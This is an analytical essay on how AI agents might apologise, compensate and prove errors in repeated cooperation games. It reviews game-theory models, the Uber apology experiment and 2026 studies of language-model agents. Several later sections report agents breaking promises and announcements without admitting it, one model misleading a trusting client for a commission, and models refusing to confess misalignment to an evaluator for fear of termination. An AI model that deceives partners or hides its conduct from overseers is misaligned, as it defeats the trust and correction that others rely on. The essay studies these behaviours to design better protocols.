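When only 1% of moves went wrong, the thresholds were similar, but apologising had a smaller advantage over revenge because there were fewer mistakes to repair. In another version, each player chose how much to offer and how much to demand. Players who demanded more than they offered always did badly. Two such players would reject each other's apologies, which is a reason for a protocol to set the same amount for both sides.

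In an extension to groups that can expel defectors, *Forgiveness as a mean to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues) found that cooperators preferred to expel nobody, or to expel defectors only briefly, unless expulsion reduced payoffs very little and there were no fines.

### Apologies that are hard to fake

In these models, a player that pays the price is always forgiven, however often it has defected. If B can sometimes recognise a fake apology, the price can be lower. Rosenstock and O’Connor (2018), in *When It’s Good to Feel Bad*, studied this as a model of guilt, which makes people willing to pay for an apology and may also show in their behaviour.

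Players play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for an average of 20 rounds, and 1% of moves are mistakes. "Guilt-prone" players cooperate until their partner defects and then defect for good, unless the partner apologises. They also apologise for their own mistakes, and their partners always believe them. Fakers defect in every round and apologise each time, but their partners believe them only with a certain probability.

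Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations to compare how often the guilt-prone strategy and permanent defection took over the population. Guilt-prone players did best with an apology cost of 0.4 when fakers succeeded 95% of the time, and 0.2 when fakers succeeded 90% of the time. At the lower success rates they tried, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve, because it harmed honest players without doing much to distinguish them from fakers.

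These costs are well below the 1 point that a single defection gains in their game. The running example shows why a low price can be enough. If A defects on purpose, claims that it made a mistake and pays p, it gains 2 − p. If B recognises the claim as false and never cooperates again, A loses future cooperation worth 18 points at δ = 0.9. If B recognises one fake apology in twenty, A expects to lose 18/20 = 0.9 points, so any price above 1.1 deters it. If B recognises one in ten, the price need only exceed 0.2, and if B recognises more than one in nine, no price is needed.

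That calculation assumes B never rejects an honest apology. If B rejects one honest apology in twenty, an honest agent loses an extra 0.9 points per slip on average. An advantage of a price is that B does not have to judge anything.

Honest agents do even better if apologising costs them less than it costs fakers. Rosenstock and O'Connor found that raising the cost for fakers alone always helped guilt-prone players. A software agent could achieve a similar effect by supporting its apology with evidence that is easy to produce after a real fault but hard to forge.

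### Ho's signalling model

The economist Benjamin Ho's 2012 model looks at apologies from the injured side. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, applied it to a firm and a customer. The firm is either good or bad, and the quality of its service depends partly on which it is and partly on luck. After a bad experience, the firm decides whether to make an apology at a cost κ. The customer then revises its estimate of the firm, finds out how good the alternative is, and stays or leaves. If π is the profit from keeping the customer, the firm apologises when

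π × (increase in the probability that the customer stays) > κ.

For example, if a relationship is worth 18 points to A, and an apology would raise the probability that B stays from 60% to 80%, A should pay up to 3.6 points for the apology.

An apology can distinguish good firms from bad ones if it is cheaper for good firms, if good firms have more to gain from keeping the customer, or if good and bad firms fail in different circumstances. Halperin and colleagues think the second condition is the most likely to hold with repeat customers, because those customers will eventually discover that a bad firm is bad and leave even if it has apologized.

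Ho's model predicts that apologies work better when they cost more, because fewer bad firms will then make them. It also predicts that they work better early in a relationship, when the customer is still unsure about the firm.

An apology should do the least good after a moderate delay, because that is the strongest sign of a bad firm. Good firms are often slightly late, and an extreme delay usually has an outside cause such as the weather.

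Repeated apologies should become less effective, and they can do harm if customers take an apology as a promise to improve. A good firm can accept the threat that a customer will leave after the next failure, because it expects to fail less often. But Halperin and colleagues point out that this threat is not renegotiation-proof, because once the firm has shown by apologising that it is good, the customer has little reason to leave after another failure.

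The last prediction is that when a firm's apology admits a particular weakness, a customer may conclude that the firm is well-intentioned but bad at, say, airport trips, and then use it less for those trips and more for others.

### How people judge costly apologies

The psychologists Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, argued that offenders must make costly apologies to convey sincerity. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues report that in Ohtsubo and Watanabe's experiment, costlier apologies conveyed sincerity better and won forgiveness more often.

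An apology can cost the offender something other than money. Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues, in *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?*, give the example of someone who cancels an important meeting to apologise as soon as possible. They tested the idea in Chile, China, Indonesia, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States by asking people to imagine that a friend had wronged them. Halperin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that costly apologies can work better than those requiring little sacrifice. But when an offender cancels a meeting, the victim doesn't receive what the offender gives up. A payment to the victim costs the offender just as much and wastes nothing, so it is usually the better choice for software agents.

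People also seem willing to go to more trouble to apologize to a valuable partner. *Checking Boxes for Making an Apology* reports this finding from Ohtsubo and Yagi (2015), but cautions that their measure, the inconvenience a person would put up with, depends on culture and context.

An apology can seem sincere to the victim without restoring the relationship. In *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, Ohtsubo and Higuchi gave people written scenarios that varied the cost of an apology and whether the offender had acted by accident, with malice or for unclear reasons. Earlier work had suggested that a costly apology for an accident seems more sincere but brings no more forgiveness. Ohtsubo and Higuchi did not reproduce that pattern, but they still found that cost was more closely tied to perceived sincerity than to forgiveness.

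Fischbacher and Utikal (2013) studied apologies in a laboratory experiment. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues cite it as showing that apologies work because they help reveal the intention behind an offence. A VoxEU article cites it as evidence that an apology can backfire if it seems insincere.

### Late rides on Uber

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories or imagined situations, but in 2017 Halperin and colleagues tested apologies on 1.5 million Uber customers in six large American markets. Their earlier analysis had found that customers who arrived very late went on to spend 5–10% less than similar customers who arrived on time.

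Customers entered the experiment when their trip was among the latest 5% in their city, which usually meant arriving 10 to 15 minutes after the time Uber had estimated. An hour later they received one of seven emails or, in the control group, nothing. One email contained only a $5 coupon. The other six contained one of three apologies, with or without the coupon. The basic apology said that the trip had taken too long, the second admitted that the estimate was Uber's fault, and the third promised to do better.

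The table shows the estimated change in customers' spending compared with the control group, after subtracting any discounts.

| Email | Over 7 days | Over 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Admission of fault | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Admission of fault and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Promise to do better | −0.2% | −1.4% |
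| Promise to do better and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

Most of the gain came from the coupon, and adding an apology to it made little difference. But the gain was 1.5%, less than a third of the loss from a late trip. Only about 30% of customers opened the emails, so the effect on those who read them may have been larger.

The evidence that coupons work better than words is weaker than the table suggests. The standard errors, between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points, are large compared with most of the effects. Before adjustment for customers' characteristics, average spending over seven days was almost the same with coupons alone ($45.74), apologies alone ($45.75) and both together ($45.65), compared with $45.42 in the control group. The difference is clearer in the number of trips. Customers with coupons took about 2.88 trips in the first week, compared with 2.85 for both the apology-only group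 and the control group.

Some of Ho's predictions fared better than others.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Costlier apologies work better | Supported by the adjusted estimates |
| Apologies work least well after moderate failures | Supported for emails with an apology and a coupon |
| Apologies work best early in a relationship | Mixed, with large uncertainty |
| Repeated apologies lose their effect or backfire | Supported |
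| Customers take fewer similar trips and more trips of other kinds | No difference found |

To test repeated apologies, Halperin and colleagues gave some customers another apology after a second or third late trip and gave others no further apology. The first apology with a coupon had raised spending by about 2% in the short term. A second made no significant difference. A third significantly reduced spending, even though it came with another $5, compared with customers who had three late trips but only two apologies.

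The researchers' VoxEU article calls explicit promises the worst kind of apology and reports that by day 84 even customers who received a promise and a coupon would have spent more without any apology. The estimated effect for that group is −0.6%, with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A coupon might increase spending without being an apology, so Halperin and colleagues looked at another Uber experiment, which sent $5 coupons at random times. Among 27,203 customers, the random coupon did significantly worse than the one sent after a late trip, and its estimated effect on spending was −8.3%. But customers could use the random coupon several times in a week and the late-trip coupon only once. Because spending was measured after discounts, part of the difference may reflect the random coupon being more generous.

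A separate experiment at Via, a ride-sharing company, gives better evidence that timing matters. A $5 coupon after a bad trip increased spending, but a random coupon had no significant effect, and neither did an apology without a coupon. However, the benefit came from apologising for late pickups, with none for late arrivals, the problem Uber had studied.

In an experiment on an auction website, however, Abeler and colleagues (2010) found that an apology without payment worked better than money. The seller offered the money in return for a better rating, and Halperin and colleagues suggest that customers may have seen it as a bribe. An agent's payment should therefore not depend on its partner deleting a complaint or correcting the record in the agent's favour.

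### When a high price discourages honesty

The main objection to charging for apologies is that a high price gives an honest agent a reason to hide its mistakes. If B has not noticed a defection, A can admit it and give up 3 points, or say nothing and perhaps lose none.

Whether A should stay silent about a mistake depends on how likely B is to discover it and what B does then. Suppose B ends cooperation when it discovers a defection that A did not admit, so that A loses 18 points at δ = 0.9. If B discovers half of these defections, A loses an average of 9 points by staying silent and does better to apologize at a price of 3. If B discovers only one in ten, A loses an average of 1.8 points by staying silent. A will then admit a mistake only at a price below 1.8, which is too low to deter deliberate defections. A price can both deter deliberate defections and leave A better off admitting mistakes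 only if B discovers more than one in nine of the defections A does not admit.

The problem is worse if B charges the same price whether or not A confesses. A should then never confess, since silence gives it a chance of paying nothing. The price of a voluntary apology has to be lower than the expected cost of concealment, which is the reason to reduce penalties for agents that report themselves. This is consistent with the simulations, where apologies did best when they cost less than the penalty for breaking the agreement.

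A fixed price can also be harder on honest agents than on exploiters. In the running example, A still has 2 points left after paying 3 for an accidental defection, but real accidents often bring the offender nothing. An agent that delivers a dataset late because its server access expired may earn 0 from that round and still owe 3, while an exploiter that sold its computing time for 5 points can pay from what it earned.

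A patient honest agent would still be willing to pay. If its accidents earn it nothing and happen in 5% of rounds, the highest price it would accept at δ = 0.9 falls from 13 to about 11.5. The greater danger is that it has no budget left to pay with, perhaps because of the same fault that caused the defection. A deposit from the operator at the start would cover this.

B can also keep the price low and limit how many apologies it accepts. Suppose it accepts at most two in ten rounds. An honest agent that slips in 5% of rounds has about a 1% chance of needing a third, compared with 62% for an exploiter that defects in 30% of rounds. B still needs the price, because an exploiter that knows the limit can defect twice and stay within it. The limit can also exclude an honest agent when one fault causes several defections, unless B again counts them as one.

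## What apologies by current AI agents predict

Charging agents for apologies works best if those that pay then cooperate. Ufeoshi and colleagues examined what language-model agents do after apologising, with and without payment. Between August and October 2026, they tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected 8,640 records of two agents deciding whether to apologise and what to do next.

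### An imposed first round

The agents did not play the round they apologised for. Instead, the experimenters told each agent what it and its partner had just done, for example that it had chosen Option A (defection) and its partner Option B (cooperation). Each agent then decided whether to apologise. If it did, it wrote a message of at most 30 words. It also picked a reason for its decision from a list that included remorse, repairing trust and politeness. The agents then saw each other's answers and chose a move for the next round, which ended the experiment.

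The game used penalties from 0 to 10, where lower is better. Subtracting a penalty from 10 and halving the result puts it on the scale of the running example.

| Outcome for the agent | Running example | Conventional | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on a cooperator | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

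Defecting on a cooperator gains 1 point in the conventional and mild versions and 2.5 in the harsh one, compared with 2 in the running example. In the harsh version, two agents that took turns defecting on each other would do as well as two that always cooperated.

In 7,680 of the records, the agents also received an account of the previous round, including who had apologised. In another 480, they saw only the latest round, and in the remaining 480, they could add compensation to an apology.

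### Who apologised

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting, whether or not their partner had defected too, and rarely apologised after cooperating. Claude was less consistent. When it saw only the latest round, it apologised in 17 of 30 cases after defecting on a cooperator and in 6 of 30 after its partner had defected on it. It also apologised after mutual cooperation, but only in the harsh version.

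Mistral's apologies are not admissions of wrongdoing, because it apologised in all 30 cases after defecting on a cooperator and also in all 30 after a partner had defected on it. With the longer history, it apologised 11 percentage points more often when only the partner had defected than when only Mistral had.

Whether Claude apologised also depended on apologies in the previous round. After defecting on a cooperator, it apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in that round, but only 23% if Claude alone had. So when Claude doesn't apologise, the reason may be only that the other agent didn't return its last apology.

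### What the agents did next

The table shows how often each agent cooperated in the round after a free apology.

| Model | After defecting on a cooperator: apologiser | After defecting on a cooperator: partner | After mutual defection: apologiser | After mutual defection: partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
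| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising, but their apologies gave the partner almost no new information. Both models apologised after nearly every defection, so a partner that knew which model it faced could have predicted the next move without reading the message.

Claude's apologies were more informative. After defecting on a cooperator, it cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. After mutual defection, the figures were 79% and 51%. But when only the partner had defected, Claude cooperated less often after apologising (48%) than after staying silent (68%). Mistral also cooperated less often after apologising when both players had defected (49%, compared with 94% without an apology).

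Partners often retaliated even when the apologiser cooperated. More than half of Gemini's victims defected in the next round, although Gemini almost always cooperated. The repair may still have worked, since a tit-for-tat player also retaliates once against a contrite offender, but the experiment ended too early to show whether cooperation resumed.

The reasons agents gave were also poor predictors of whether cooperation would follow. When Claude had defected on a cooperator and chose "repair trust" as its reason, both agents cooperated next in about 74% of cases. When a Mistral agent playing another Mistral agent chose the same reason after the same outcome, both cooperated in only 23% of cases and both defected in 49%.

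Some agents proposed cooperation and then defected. In one game, Claude suggested that both choose Option B, then chose Option A while its partner cooperated. In other games, the agents seem to have confused the options. One Claude agent proposed that both "cooperate with OptionA", which meant defection, and both then chose it. The agent did as it proposed, but its partner would have been wrong to expect cooperation. Ufeoshi and colleagues do not establish whether such messages were confused or strategic, and the exchanges they print do not show how common either was.

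### Apologies with compensation

In the second experiment, an apologising agent could pay part of its partner's penalty. Agents paid only after they had defected. The next table covers the 30 cases per model in which an agent had defected on a cooperator. All four models apologised every time. Payments use the same scale as the running example.

| Model | Cases with a payment | Average payment | Both cooperated after a payment | Both cooperated without a payment |
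|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 2.2 | 29 of 29 | only one case |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 2.5 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 1.9 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 1.8 | 1 of 30 | no cases |

In the conventional and mild versions, the victim had received 0 points instead of 4, and the payments covered about half of that loss on average.

Gemini's results are the best evidence that payment can help. Gemini cooperated in all 30 cases. Its partner cooperated in all eight cases with a payment, but in only four of the 22 without one. This difference is too large to attribute to chance. However, Gemini chose when to pay, so its paid apologies may have differed from the others in ways that also affected its partner.

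Claude shows the opposite pattern. After transferring penalty points, it cooperated in only five of 14 cases. In one game, it transferred 2 points as "a small gesture to rebuild trust" and recommended that both players choose Option A. Both players then defected.

Mistral's payments mostly failed because the recipient defected. Mistral cooperated after paying in 18 of the 30 cases, and its partner defected in 17 of those. A protocol that requires compensation from the offender should therefore also specify what the injured agent must do in return, such as cooperate in the next round or after an agreed number of rounds.

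Mistral also paid in all 30 cases after mutual defection, and both agents cooperated in eight of them. Both sides were Mistral agents in the same position, so the partner probably offered a payment too, and the payments would have partly or wholly cancelled out. Agents that exchange equal payments give up nothing, so a protocol should count only the net amount as the cost of an apology.

In all 30 cases where a partner had defected on it, Mistral apologised, offered nothing, and then defected. In 21 of those cases, the partner cooperated and got 0 points.

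### Why this is a test of follow-through

The experimenters supplied the defection that each agent apologised for and gave no cause for it, so no agent had defected by choice or by mistake. The results therefore show whether agents cooperate after apologising, but cannot show whether apologies for accidents differ from apologies for exploitation. To test that, experimenters would have to let agents play, reverse some of their moves at random, and compare the messages sent after reversed moves with those sent after deliberate defections.

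The experimenters also did not assign apologies at random. Whatever led Claude to apologise in some games may have led it to cooperate too, in which case requiring Claude to apologise every time would not make it more cooperative. Asking an agent whether to apologise may also produce apologies it would not have offered unasked.

Each model was paired only with a copy of itself, so the results do not show how GPT-5.5 would respond to an apology from Mistral. The differences between partners could be large. In the compensation experiment, after cooperating with a defector, Mistral agents defected in 59 of 60 cases, Gemini agents in 39, Claude agents in 28 and GPT-5.5 agents in two.

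The compensation also required less sacrifice than it appeared to. Agents saw the adjusted penalties before choosing their next move, but the transfer didn't change what they could still earn or lose. And since the experimenters observed only one further move, an agent that cooperated once and then went back to defecting would count as having followed through.

### Free messages and broken promises

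Other experiments let agents communicate over several rounds or with different models. None studied apologies for accidents, but they show how reliable agents' statements about their own moves are.

If agents seldom lied about their intentions, and expected the same of others, letting them talk could reveal that a defection was a slip, which the move alone could not. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the running payoffs. When each agent could send one free sentence before every move, cooperation rose from 58.6% to 82.1% of moves, and mutual cooperation from 42.2% to 72.3% of rounds.

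Much of this gain came from agents switching less often between cooperation and defection. Without messages, more than 80% of the agents running on Qwen and Granite switched every round. Qwen's cooperation rate rose from 44% to 91% with messages, while Gemma and Falcon, which had switched less often, gained only about ten points each. The meaning of the messages explains only part of the change. Lorè and colleagues replayed Qwen's decisions across four games and found that a real message from the partner reduced the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points, while unrelated text about the sky being blue reduced it by 7.4.

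They also tested how a message interacts with the partner's last move. When the partner had just chosen the option that means defection in the prisoner's dilemma, all four models were more likely to keep switching if the message stated an intention to seek mutual benefit than if it was openly selfish. The difference ranged from less than 1 point for Falcon to 24 points for Gemma. Friendly words after a defection may therefore make the recipient's behaviour harder to predict.

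Larger models often break promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models what it had publicly promised to do in six kinds of one-off game, then let it choose freely. On average the models broke 56.6% of their promises, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. When breaking a promise could benefit the model without harming the group, they broke it 73% of the time, compared with 38% when the benefit came at a cost to the group.

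Most of the models usually broke promises without acknowledging it in their reasoning. The models had not made these promises themselves and were instructed to maximise their own outcome, so the rates may overstate how often they would break promises they had made. But a partner that reads an agent's reasoning should not expect to find an admission of a broken promise.

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agents made their own announcements. Five agents played in a group for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. One of the games resembles a prisoner's dilemma among five diners who split a bill. If all order the cheap dish, each gets 3 points, and if all order the expensive one, each gets 2. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8.

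GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in this game, and Llama 4 Maverick broke 98%. In nearly all of these cases, the agent had already described the mismatch in its private plan. But a broken announcement is not always a defection. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while Llama agents did the reverse and earned almost 3 points each. How often a model broke its announcements could also vary widely between games. Claude Opus 4.6 broke 62% of its announcements in a game where someone had to volunteer to bear a cost, and none in a game that paid everyone according to the lowest effort in the group.

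Honest announcements did not guarantee cooperation. When a Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents in the dining game, both models began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish truthfully. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, yet they still earned only 2 points each. An agent that keeps a trust score should record its partner's honesty and cooperation separately.

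An agent that believes other agents' announcements can be exploited. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points a round while they earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others ordered the expensive one anyway. The gap widened when Llama spoke last, after hearing everyone else. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to Llama treating announcements as commitments. But two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 points more than the GPT-5.2 agents did, so which agents get exploited depends on the group as well as the model.

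Trust also made deception easier in an experiment with older models. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025), one agent recommended a restaurant to another that wanted authentic local food. The adviser earned a commission only for recommending a tourist restaurant. Without being told to deceive, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended the tourist restaurant in 85% of games when the client trusted it fully and both could see past consultations. Across the models, advisers that chose to mislead nearly always succeeded. However, the prompt told advisers to balance their business needs against their reputation, which may have encouraged them to take the commission.

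Pham also told agents that they had become misaligned and let them either confess to an evaluator or deceive it. Confession could lead to termination, and none of the four models ever confessed. The scenario is artificial, but the result fits the concern that severe penalties discourage agents from admitting what they have done.

### How to respond to an apology in words

If A defects and then apologises without paying, B can use the apology to update its estimate of what A will do next. B should not use it to judge whether the defection was deliberate, because no experiment has shown that agents apologise differently for accidental and deliberate defections.

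Let c be the probability that A cooperates in the next round, and let F = δ/(1 − δ) be the value of future rounds relative to that one. Suppose that if both cooperate, they continue to do so, and that otherwise both defect for good. In the running example, B does better to cooperate than to defect if

c > 1/(2F − 1).

At δ = 0.9, F is 9 and the threshold is about 6%, so B should try cooperating even with a model that apologises and then defects half the time, and usually also with one that does not apologise. At δ = 0.6, F is 1.5 and the threshold is 50%, so an apology could change B's decision. With the experiment's rates as a rough guide, B should cooperate with Claude after it has defected and apologised (73%), but not if it has defected without apologising (41%). After mutual defection with Mistral, B should cooperate if Mistral does not apologise (94%), but if it does, the chance is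 49%, just below the threshold.

These rates come from agents that interacted with copies of themselves under different payoffs, so B should replace them with A's own record as soon as B has one. If B knows neither A's model nor A's record, it should ignore the apology.

B can make A's apology more useful by asking A to state its next move in the terms of their contract. "I will choose Option B in round 5" is better than "I want to rebuild trust". It is no harder for A to say, but it would reveal that A has confused the two options before B loses anything from the mistake. B can also compare the statement with what A then does. If A breaks that promise, B should not accept another apology that A gives up nothing to make.

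## Verifying a claim that a defection was an error

An apology in words gives B little reason to think that a defection was accidental, so A may offer to prove it. Checking the proof takes time and money, so it is worth doing only if B would cooperate better knowing what A intended. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, measured this benefit in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with people. They kept the rules of their earlier experiment, in which the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8, but this time they showed some players both the move their partner had chosen and the move the computer carried out.

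The 338 participants included comparison groups that saw only the actual moves or played without errors. The table shows how often players cooperated in the last four games of each session.

| Benefit of cooperation relative to its cost | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Seeing intentions restored cooperation to roughly the level of games without errors. It also changed which strategies scored well. When the benefit was low and intentions were hidden, permanent defection would have earned 3.7 points a game, more than any other strategy in use. When intentions were visible, it would have earned 4.1, compared with 5.5 for copying the partner's last intended move. Three of the four comparison groups came from the earlier experiment, so chance differences between groups of participants may explain some of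 the gap.

When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, players responded to the intention 82% of the time. But in the low-benefit game, about 15% of players used a strategy that punished defections they could see were accidental. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players disliked earning less than their partner, or feared that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first. Compensation would make up the difference in earnings, so an agent that can prove its error should still offer it.

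The players in this experiment got free, always correct information about their partner's intention, but B has to pay for an audit that may be wrong.

### How often to audit

In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend analysed a similar problem, known as costly state verification. An investor cannot see how much a business has earned, but can pay to find out. In Townsend's basic model, the best contract has the business pay a fixed sum, and the investor checks the accounts only if the business says it cannot pay. An agent that claims error is also claiming to owe less, so B needs to check only the agents that make this claim. B can reduce the number of checks further by checking a random share of them.

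Suppose the terms charge a penalty L for a deliberate defection and nothing for an honest error. If A defected on purpose and admits it, it pays L. If it claims an error instead, B audits the claim with probability a. An audit exposes a share h of false claims, and A then pays L plus a fine F. A false claim therefore costs ah(L + F) on average, and A gains nothing by making one if

a ≥ L/(h(L + F)).

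With L = 3, F = 12 and h = 0.8, B has to audit 3/(0.8 × 15) = 25% of claims. Auditing about 17% would cancel the 2 points that A gains by defecting, but an agent that had already defected would then do better by lying about it.

Audits can also reject honest claims. If they do so 5% of the time, an honest claimant has a 25% × 5% = 1.25% chance of losing 15 points, an average loss of about 0.19 points per claim. A larger fine does not change this average, because B then needs fewer audits.

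| Fine | Share of claims audited | Share of honest claims punished | Payment when punished | Average loss per honest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62.5% | 3.1% | 6 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 25% | 1.25% | 15 | 0.19 |
| 27 | 12.5% | 0.6% | 30 | 0.19 |

If an audit rejects a share f of honest claims and a share h of false ones, an honest agent loses an average of L × f/h. It should therefore care more about the accuracy of the audit than about the size of the fine. If audits rejected honest and false claims equally often, the honest agent would lose L, the same as if B accepted no excuses.

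A's willingness to pay also limits the fine. At δ = 0.9, A would give up at most 18 points to keep the relationship, so it would pay a fine of 15, but it would pay 30 only if it had left a deposit. At δ = 0.6 the limit is 3 points, which leaves no room for a fine. Without a fine, even auditing every claim would not deter lying, because a fifth of false claims would still succeed.

B also has to keep auditing even when audits seem unnecessary. If the audit rate deters all false claims, every audit confirms an honest error, and B is tempted to stop auditing to save effort. Agents that expect B to stop will start lying again. Software that neither side controls can prevent this by choosing at random which claims to audit.

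A can owe B damages whatever caused the defection, so B does not need an audit to collect them. Excusing honest errors would only shift the 3-point loss from A to B and add the work of auditing. An audit is more useful for deciding whether to end the relationship, because ending it after an honest error loses 37 of the 60 points in the running example.

### Logs and receipts

The easiest evidence for A to supply is its own log. Digital signatures, and codes that link each entry to the one before, help B detect later changes to the log, but they cannot reveal an event that A never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) therefore requires a comparison with a record that the agent does not write. Before anyone reads the records, the parties should also agree on which policy applies, which actions and dates the claim covers, which records they need and who writes them,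 and how to reach a verdict.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case of a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server that issues approvals has no record of approving it. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the firm's claim. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour has been lost, so the verdict is "undecidable". Even complete records would not show what the person who clicked "confirm" understood or intended.

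Agents need to agree in advance what happens when the evidence can't settle whether a defection was an error. If missing records always count against A, it can lose its case because someone else's storage failed, but if they always count in its favour, it can gain by not keeping any. A reasonable rule is to count a missing record against the agent responsible for keeping it.

Records from outsiders are harder for A to alter. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt, encrypt it so only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The receipt records the time and whether the call succeeded, failed or was refused. If A's access to a data server expired at eleven, the server's receipt could prove that the server refused A's call an hour before the dataset was due.

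This evidence has gaps too. If A never tried to connect, there is no receipt, and a service that colludes with A's operator can sign a false one. Figuera also acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Only the owner can read the receipts, so B depends on the owner to disclose the relevant ones, and the owner could disclose only those that help its case. A genuine receipt shows that A had no access at eleven, but not whether A let its access expire on purpose.

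### Running the task again

An auditor could also give A the same task again and see whether it fails in the same way. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Repair or Resample?* why the result can mislead. They ran 200 web tasks on three systems of collaborating language-model agents and collected 536 failures. They then repeated each failed task three times with the same model at a temperature of 0, which is supposed to minimise randomness.

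One study compared complete reruns with SymTrace, a system that records each exchange with the model and its tools. SymTrace restarts the agents and gives them the recorded answers up to the step where the failure occurred, checking that each request matches the original. From that step on, the agents run live.

| Method | Same failure in a single run | Same failure in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
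| Complete rerun | 68.0% | 41.4% |
| SymTrace replay | 80.8% | 52.4% |

A complete rerun can differ from the original run from the first step, and each early difference affects what follows. SymTrace prevents differences before the failure by reusing recorded steps, but it can't prevent those that come after. In one case, three replays with identical histories produced three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the repeated one because of a rate limit. SymTrace also had only two or three recorded steps to reuse in 71% of cases, and its advantage over a complete rerun was largest, about 26 percentage points, when it could reuse nine or more. Some failures counted as not reproduced probably were reproduced, since all five confirmed mistakes in a check of the automated judge were real reproductions that it had missed.

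Suppose B rejected a claim of error whenever one rerun failed to reproduce the problem. At these rates, B would reject 32% of honest claims after a complete rerun and 19% after a replay. If audits still caught 80% of false claims, an honest agent would lose about 1.2 points per claim with complete reruns and 0.7 with replays, compared with 0.19 in the earlier example.

A successful rerun is also weak evidence of whether A could have succeeded the first time. Luan and colleagues took 54 tasks that the agents had originally completed and reran each one three times, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

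To test A's motive, the auditor can replay the history up to the defection and change one circumstance. This is better than simply reproducing the failure, because an exploiter given the same opportunity may well defect again. If A delivered late after selling its computing time, the auditor can guarantee A the money from the sale and see whether it still delivers late. If A blames its expired access, the auditor can restore it. Outcomes vary so much between runs that the auditor needs many runs with and without the change. It also has to keep A from recognising the test, since an agent that knows it is being audited has a reason to behave well.

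### Disclosed code

If A's decisions come from a readable program, B can check before the game whether any part of it would make A defect on a cooperating partner. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains that such a game is in program equilibrium when neither player could gain by replacing its program after seeing the other's.

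A simple example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Two copies will cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because a player that changed its program to defect would face defection in return. But one extra space in either program's text would make both defect.

If A discloses its code, B can work out what A should have done in round 3 and compare it with what A did. If the code called for cooperation, the defection came from an execution fault or wrong input. For this to work, A must prove that it was running the disclosed version, which is made harder because A's behaviour depends on its tools and permissions as well as its model.

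Publishing a language model's weights would not help B in the same way, because nobody can read a strategy from billions of numbers. But *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* found that language-model agents can write programs that analyse and adapt to an opponent's code. An operator could therefore have the model write a short program that makes the moves. B could then audit the program, though not the model's reasons for writing it.

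### The agent's own account

An agent's written reasoning seems to be the most direct evidence of its intention. Reasoning recorded before the defection is more useful than an explanation written afterwards. If A's notes from the previous day already give the deadline in the wrong time zone, A probably did not invent the mistake as an excuse. But a model can break a promise without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the defection may have been deliberate even if the notes contain no plan to defect.

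A model's explanation of a failure also depends on whose role it takes. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed six models 100 failures involving a planning agent and an agent that carried out its instructions. Each model judged every failure twice, once as the agent under review and once as an outside auditor. In 23–31% of cases, a model blamed outside causes when judging as the agent but blamed the agent when judging as the auditor. The opposite happened in 3–10% of cases.

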